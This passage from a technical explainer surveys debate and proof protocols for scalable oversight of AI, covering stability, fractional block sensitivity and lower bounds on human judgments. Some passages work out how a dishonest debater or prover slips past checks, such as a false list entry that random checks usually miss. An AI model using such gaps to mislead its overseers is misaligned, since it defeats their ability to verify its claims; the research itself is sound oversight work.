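The oracle results for co-NP and PSPACE concern problems that may be too hard for any realistic prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved a similar result for computations that the prover can easily carry out. For some computations of t steps that query a random oracle, the verifier must make a number of queries at least proportional to t, so it saves at most a constant factor over running the computation itself. This holds even if the proof is interactive and only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power. When the computation makes no oracle queries, proofs that only resist such cheaters can reduce the verifier's work to a power of log t.

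Suppose, for example, that the person would consider 501 of 1,000 contracts fair, and that an honest prover can convince a judge who asks about only ten. There is at least one fair contract that the judge asks about with probability at most 10/501, or about 2%. If the person considered that contract unfair, the contracts would be split 500 to 500, but a prover who behaved the same way would still convince the judge almost as often.

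Two debaters can settle this case. Alice lists all 1,000 answers, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge asks the person about that contract. Both debaters need to know only 1,000 answers, so they don't need unlimited computing power. The second debater therefore makes up for the judge's limited questions when the list is short enough to write down, but not when it has 2^100 entries.

### Oracles that answer at field elements

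One way to recover proofs with a single prover is to assume an oracle that gives more information. Fortnow showed that IP = PSPACE holds relative to certain oracles that answer yes-or-no questions and also give the values of the corresponding polynomial at other points. He took this as evidence that the algebra prevents the theorem from relativizing. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani had instead attributed the failure to a verifier's ability to check a computation one small piece at a time. Aaronson and Wigderson later generalized access to such polynomials into a concept called algebrization, in which one of the machines can also query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle.

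*How to Avoid Debate* applies the same idea to AI safety. Suppose a computation asks an oracle S questions, and the oracle's answers come from a polynomial of degree d. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover constructs a polynomial G whose value at i is the i-th question, and a polynomial F that gives the oracle's answer to G(z) for every field element z. It commits to both cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
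2. The prover shows, with a standard cryptographic proof, that the computation outputs yes if its questions and answers are the ones in G and F.
3. The verifier picks a random field element u and receives G(u) and F(u). It then checks with one oracle query that the answer to G(u) really is F(u).

If any of the recorded answers is wrong, F differs from the polynomial of correct answers. Both have degree at most S × d, so they agree on at most that many field elements. With a million questions, degree 100 and a field of 2^128 elements, the verifier misses the difference with probability at most about 3 × 10^-31, apart from the small chance that the cheater breaks the cryptography. The proof works even if the output depends on every answer.

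The verifier's only query, however, is at G(u), which is almost certainly not a yes-or-no question. *How to Avoid Debate* assumes that everyone can query the oracle at any field element. This is a much stronger assumption than low degree, because every yes-or-no function of 100 bits agrees with some polynomial of degree at most 100. It is reasonable for a database, since a computer can read all the entries and calculate the polynomial's value at any point. It could also hold for an AI model that imitates human judgment, if someone converted the model into a suitable polynomial. But the proof would then be about the model's answers, which may differ from the person's.

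*How to Avoid Debate* also gives proofs for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. A majority of one among 1,000 answers isn't robust. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes proofs for robust computations more efficient by resetting the prover to earlier states.

Extending a problem to a large finite field gives debaters more evidence, since a lie on a single path would show up almost everywhere in the field, but they may be unable to use it. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving notes that such an extension always produces plenty of independent evidence. That is why their protocol also requires Alice to know how to answer the claims correctly. Without that requirement, the evidence could consist of claims about sums over 2^99 assignments, which a polynomial-time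 Alice can't compute in general. The debaters would still have to compute these sums even if the judge could evaluate the polynomial anywhere.

### What the judge can check

If a formula contains no human judgment, a human judge with a computer can run the sum-check verifier unchanged, and the only difficulty is that the prover must know the count.

The judge can check the arithmetic of a formula that contains human judgments as long as someone has written out the whole computation, including every answer it uses. For the 1,000 contracts, a table of answers is enough. A computer can evaluate the table's polynomial at any field element in a few thousand steps, or simply count the yes answers. Either way, the judge learns that the total follows from the table. To find out whether the table records what the person thinks, the judge still has to ask the person about all 1,000 contracts or rely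 on an opponent who knows which entry is wrong.

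## What debate can decide when the answer has a margin

A debater who can't compute an exact count may still be able to defend a claim that holds by a comfortable margin. If a person would consider 800 of 1,000 contracts fair, a few wrong entries in Alice's list don't change the majority, and Bob doesn't need to know which entries they are. Since 2023, researchers have designed several protocols that rely on such a margin. They differ in how they measure the margin and in what happens to a claim without one.

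### When human answers vary

In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less work. In a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, human answers can vary. A machine M runs for T steps, some of which require a human judgment. Alice claims that M accepts with probability at least two thirds, and Bob disputes this.

The protocol requires M to be K-Lipschitz. This limits how much M's acceptance probability can change when another oracle O′ replaces the human oracle O:

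|Pr[M accepts with O] − Pr[M accepts with O′]| < K × (largest change in the probability of yes for any one question)

K can be as large as about T. Suppose M asks T = 1,000 questions and accepts only if every answer is yes, and people always say yes. If each answer were instead yes with probability 0.998, an error of 2/T that a judge could easily miss, M's acceptance probability would fall from 1 to 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%.

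A majority vote with a clear margin is much less sensitive. Suppose M takes the majority of its answers and each is yes with probability 2/3. Reversing the outcome requires lowering all these probabilities below 1/2, a change of more than 1/6, so K is below 6 however many answers there are. But if each answer is a fair coin toss, K is about 0.8√T.

In the debate, Alice goes through the computation and states a probability for each answer. The debaters jointly generate random numbers that neither of them controls, and use these to draw the answers from Alice's probabilities. Bob can stop the debate at any step. If he does, the judge puts that step's question to many people and compares the result with Alice's probability. For example, Alice might review studies of caffeine and learning and say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob stops the debate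 there, people read the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The judge only has to detect errors of about 1/K, because smaller ones can't add up to a large change in the output. Detecting errors of this size by sampling takes on the order of K² human answers. The debaters' running time is of order K²T log T. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 and a dishonest one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate can widen this gap.

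The judge therefore saves work only if K is well below √T. For a majority vote over coin tosses, which has no margin, K is about √T. The constants are also large. Even with K = 1, the published formula requires the judge to ask the disputed question about 20 million times.

### Stability

In a recursive debate, Alice expands only the disputed part of her argument, whereas doubly-efficient debate requires her to write out all of it. She divides a claim into q subclaims, the debate continues with one of them, and after d levels a person judges the remaining claim. Everyone agrees on a rule for when the subclaims make a claim true, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true".

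In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the margin of such a step with the stability parameter ρ. Suppose we replace the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, each wrong with probability at most ε. The step is ρ-stable if, for every ε and any correlation between the errors, the rule's output is then wrong with probability at most ρε.

The definition in an earlier preprint used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely an answer is given other answers, and this made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, which describe each answer on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors.

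The difference matters when errors coincide. Suppose 99 subclaims are all true, but someone gets all of them wrong with probability 10% and all of them right otherwise. Each answer has a marginal error of 10%, but if one is wrong, the others are too. A majority vote over these answers fails 10% of the time, whereas it would almost never fail if the errors were independent.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies, say, 95% confidence in the conclusion. No argument can increase confidence this way under the corrected definition, because the errors might all occur together. So ρ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims affect the conclusion, and an error can grow by a factor of ρ at every level.

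The corrected condition is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used to study how many queries a computation needs. A sensitive block is a set of answers that changes the rule's output if they are all reversed at once. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the blocks containing any one answer can have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight of all the blocks under these limits.

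Each weight, multiplied by ε, can be treated as the probability that exactly the answers in that block are wrong. The limit on the weights then means that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the sum of these probabilities is the probability that the output is wrong. A step is therefore ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

### The majority of 99 papers

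In Li and colleagues' example of the 99 papers, a claim is true if most of the papers are correct and support it. If k papers do, where k is at least 50, overturning the majority takes at least k − 49 errors among them.

If someone picks k − 49 of the k papers at random and gets all of them wrong, each paper is wrong with probability (k − 49)/k, and the majority is always overturned. So ρ is at least k/(k − 49). It can't be larger, because if each of the k papers is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of errors among them is at most kε. Each overturned majority uses up at least k − 49 errors, so the probability of one is at most kε/(k − 49). Therefore

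ρ = k / (k − 49)

If Alice lists k supporting papers but the claim is false, at least k − 49 of her entries must be wrong. The last column below, found by the same calculation, gives the number of entries Bob has to check, picking at random without repeats, to include a wrong one with probability at least 99%.

| Papers on Alice's list (k) | Wrong entries if the claim is false | ρ | Papers to check |
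|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | at least 6 | 9.2 | 29 |
| 60 | at least 11 | 5.5 | 19 |
| 66 | at least 17 | 3.9 | 14 |
| 99 | at least 50 | 2.0 | 7 |

Under a rule that requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q when they are all true, because an error about any one of them would change the result. If exactly one subclaim is false, ρ is 1, because only an error about that subclaim can change the result, so a counterexample is as stable as an argument can be.

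### Spot checks compared with samples

For a long list, suppose Alice marks a fraction 1/2 + g of the entries as supporting her, when in fact at most half of them do. At least a fraction g of the whole list is then marked wrongly. A random entry from those she marked is wrong with probability at least g/(1/2 + g), which is 1/ρ with

ρ = 1 + 1/(2g)

About 4.6ρ checks are enough to find a wrong entry with probability 99%, which is roughly 2.3/g checks when g is small. Sampling the list without a debater takes about 2.3/g² entries for the same reliability.

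| Margin g | ρ | Spot checks of Alice's list | Samples without a debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 26 | 231 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 233 | 23,026 |
| 0.001 | 501 | 2,305 | about 2.3 million |
| 2^-100 | about 6 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^60 |

Alice's list helps because it contains a prediction for every entry, so a single wrong entry refutes it. A sampled entry on its own hardly changes the odds on which side has the majority.

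A debater reduces the number of checks needed to about its square root, which helps a lot when the margin is 0.01 but makes no practical difference when it is 2^-100. The formula "(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99) OR x100" has a margin of 2^-100, and with a margin that small, checking Alice's list at random takes more checks than the formula has assignments.

### Prover-estimator debate

Spot checks work for a list, but a recursive debate can run into obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the false subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, Bob therefore only has to estimate probabilities rather than find the false subclaim, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

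1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob states a joint probability distribution for the truth of the subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw from this distribution assigns true or false to each subclaim, and the agreed rule turns these values into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
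5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's marginal probability for it.
6. After d levels, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes at each level are ρ times those at the level before. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among q, and neither debater can tell which one it is. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice can't benefit from the flaw, because whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is then off by only 1/q.

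An honest Alice answers everything truthfully and always picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. If Bob's probability for the current claim is off by e, he loses e times the current stakes in the comparison in step 4, unless he also misjudges the subclaims. If his largest error on a subclaim is e′, stability ensures that misjudging them reduces this loss by at most ρe′ times the current stakes. But the stakes at the next level are ρ times higher, so he loses at least that much there because of the error e′. Bob therefore does best by being honest from the start.

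The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is ρ-stable at every step, she has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly. His strategy is a circuit of size of order q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and each gate can run Alice's program.

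Soundness doesn't require stability. An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it can't help a dishonest one.

Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's only if q and ρ^d are fairly small. The factor 2^(3q) comes from writing down a probability for every combination of answers, and with 99 papers in a single step it is about 10^89. The allowance η must also be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or we couldn't use the bound to distinguish an Alice who is usually right from one who is usually wrong. Bob's circuit therefore grows like ρ^(2d+2).

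The proof constructs Bob's circuit by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the true ones. Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires knowing the true probabilities. The proof shows that a small enough circuit exists, and the hope is that training would find something similar. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, not for each one individually.

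### Letting Bob object to a thin margin

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice must state an answer to every subclaim as well as to the original question, and she loses at once if her answers don't add up to her conclusion. Bob then calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the step, taking her answers as correct. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they continue with it. At the last level, a human judges whether Alice's answer is right.

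Bob chooses the subclaims with unequal probabilities. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. By a standard theorem about linear programs, the smallest possible sum equals the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. With 66 supporting papers, each of them has weight 1/17 and the other 33 have weight zero, so Bob simply picks a supporting paper at random. (For an arbitrary rule the calculation can be slow, because there can be nearly 2^q sensitive blocks.)

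If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, so are some of her answers to the subclaims. Correcting all of these would change her conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times raises this to 99% and takes 293 human judgments, one per debate. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments.

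Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to know which of her answers are wrong or tailor his strategy to hers. For every question, honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. As before, Alice has to be able to answer all the subclaims herself.

### A lower bound on the number of judgments

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is an oracle. Suppose that every step of a correct argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and that no two subclaims at the lowest level ask the same question. Any checker with an error probability of at most δ must then make at least

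(1 − 2δ) ρ^d

oracle queries. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and discuss it with Alice for as long as it likes.

The proof resembles the one for hidden contracts. The lowest level of the argument has so many different sensitive blocks that, for at least one of them, a checker making m queries has probability at most m/ρ^d of looking inside. Reversing the judgments in that block makes the conclusion false, and the checker will probably not notice.

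For a list of 50 supporting papers out of 99, the bound at 1% error is 49 queries, so Bob has to check nearly all of them. For a list of 66, the bound is only 4 queries.

The bound is on the total number of queries Bob and the judge make. If Bob already knows what people would say about all 99 papers, the judge needs only one query, as with the list of 1,000 contracts. Doubly-efficient debate works this way when people's answers are fixed, but Bob's work then grows with the size of the whole argument, which can have q^d parts. Li and colleagues leave open whether a new protocol could use Bob's knowledge without making him go through the whole argument.

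### A single prover with a robust computation

A margin can also replace the second debater, as in the proofs for robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate*. A computation is ε-robust if it tolerates errors in up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. In the simplest protocol, the prover writes down every question and answer, commits to them cryptographically, and then proves that the computation outputs yes with these answers. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and asks the oracle about each.

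If the correct output is no, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The verifier misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%, and repeating the check lowers this further. When 66 of 99 papers form the majority, changing any 16 answers leaves the majority the same, so ε is 16/99 and the verifier checks 2/ε entries, rounded up to 13.

This kind of robustness is stricter than a low ρ. An ε-robust computation always has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, but a computation with low fractional block sensitivity may not be robust. Suppose a computation asks 1,000 questions, but its output depends only on the first answer. Its fractional block sensitivity is 1, and Bob would check that answer at once. But the computation isn't robust, and a verifier who opens 20 random entries has only a 2% chance of seeing the one that matters.

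The rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues also needs about 1/ε oracle queries, but it doesn't use cryptography. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks one question, then restores the saved state and asks another. If the prover has no storage outside that state, it keeps no record of earlier questions and can't adapt its answers to them.

Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. As the number of votes rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, with an error probability of about one in a trillion.

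The number stayed constant because the margin did. The researchers had chosen test images with a clear margin, where changing about 30% of the votes would not have altered the result. They acknowledge that for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have sampled about as many votes without a prover. Proofs of this kind are useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, or when later questions depend on earlier answers.

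*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making a task robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps with scattered mistakes but not with shared ones, which can give a wrong answer a wide margin. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asks what happens if people always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving replies that such a systematic bias can make the conclusion wrong even if someone carries out the whole computation without shortcuts.

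### True claims that lose

The protocols treat a claim without a margin in different ways.

| Protocol | Required margin | Human judgments | If the margin is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate with varying answers | K-Lipschitz computation | order K² | either debater may win wrongly |
| Prover-estimator debate | ρ-stable argument | one per debate | a true claim may lose |
| Sensitivity-based debate | sensitivity at most ρ at each step | one per debate, in order ρ^d debates | a true claim loses |
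| Single-prover proofs | ε-robust computation | order 1/ε | a false claim may pass |

Wrongly assuming a margin is riskiest in single-prover proofs. Suppose the verifier believes that a computation over 1,000 answers is robust with ε = 0.1 and therefore opens 20 entries. If a single answer can decide the result, a prover who lies about that answer escapes detection with probability 98%, so the verifier has to be sure of the margin beforehand. In prover-estimator debate and sensitivity-based debate, Alice has to supply the margin, and she is the one harmed if it is missing.

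In sensitivity-based debate with a limit of ρ = 4, an honest Alice needs 66 supporting papers out of 99 to win. With 65, her sensitivity is 65/16, or about 4.06, and she loses even though nearly two thirds of the papers support her. She could win by adding one false entry to her list, which 16 random checks would miss about 78% of the time. The judge would then accept a true conclusion from a list with one false entry. If the papers were split 50 to 49, she would need 16 false entries, and 16 checks would almost certainly find at least one.

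True claims with thin margins have to lose because their debates can look exactly like debates about false claims. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 subclaims to be true, and Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. If Alice is honest and all 100 are true, Bob's estimate for any subclaim she picks is off by one percentage point. If she has hidden a false subclaim that neither of them can find, his estimates are as good as anyone's. Raising the limit to ρ = 100 would let the honest Alice win, but it would also increase the resources the debate requires.

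Alice may have several arguments for a true answer, and she needs only one with enough margin. If the literature is almost evenly divided, she may be able to cite a large trial instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to favor arguments with enough margin, because Alice loses on average when she uses others. In software, Alice would write enough tests that the code still looks correct even if Bob doubts any one of them.

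### Arguments in which every step must hold

What debate can decide therefore depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes doubted that enough of them do, because stability excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

This comment was about the 2025 definition, but it also applies to the corrected one. A proof with 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 1,024. Alice can halve it repeatedly, which gives ρ = 2 at each of ten levels, but 2^10 is 1,024, so Bob saves no work. Any computation can be divided in this way, so a recursive argument always exists, but there may not be one that takes less work to check than the whole computation.

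Barnes also argued that some things can be known without a compact and stable argument for them, citing Paul Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A system that has learned a language only from untranslated text might interpret a sentence correctly but have no short argument that would convince a person. Barnes thought such cases might be rare, and acknowledged that people in the earlier debate experiments might have done better by giving more independent lines of evidence.

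Jacob Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist. In one of Pfau's tests, the debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem but the judge can't, and the question is whether the proof uses another particular theorem. It is not obvious what would count as independent evidence for the answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose requiring debaters to prove every mathematical subclaim formally in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step, and to debate only the claims that depend on human judgment. Checking all 1,024 steps this way takes little computation, so it doesn't matter that a single error would ruin the proof. The proposal rests on what they call an optimistic hope that every important question belongs to one of two groups: those that depend precisely on each step, such as mathematical proofs, and those that don't, such as conclusions from noisy experiments.

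Legal contracts don't fit easily into either group. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used them as the motivating example for doubly-efficient debate, noting that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract may be acceptable only if every clause is, and deciding whether a clause is acceptable takes human judgment, which Lean can't check. If people agree about each clause and the contract is short enough for both debaters to read in full, Bob can point to the bad clause and the judge needs to read only that clause. If the contract is too long for that, or people disagree about the clauses, a single bad clause is as hard to find as a single wrong paper when the majority is one.
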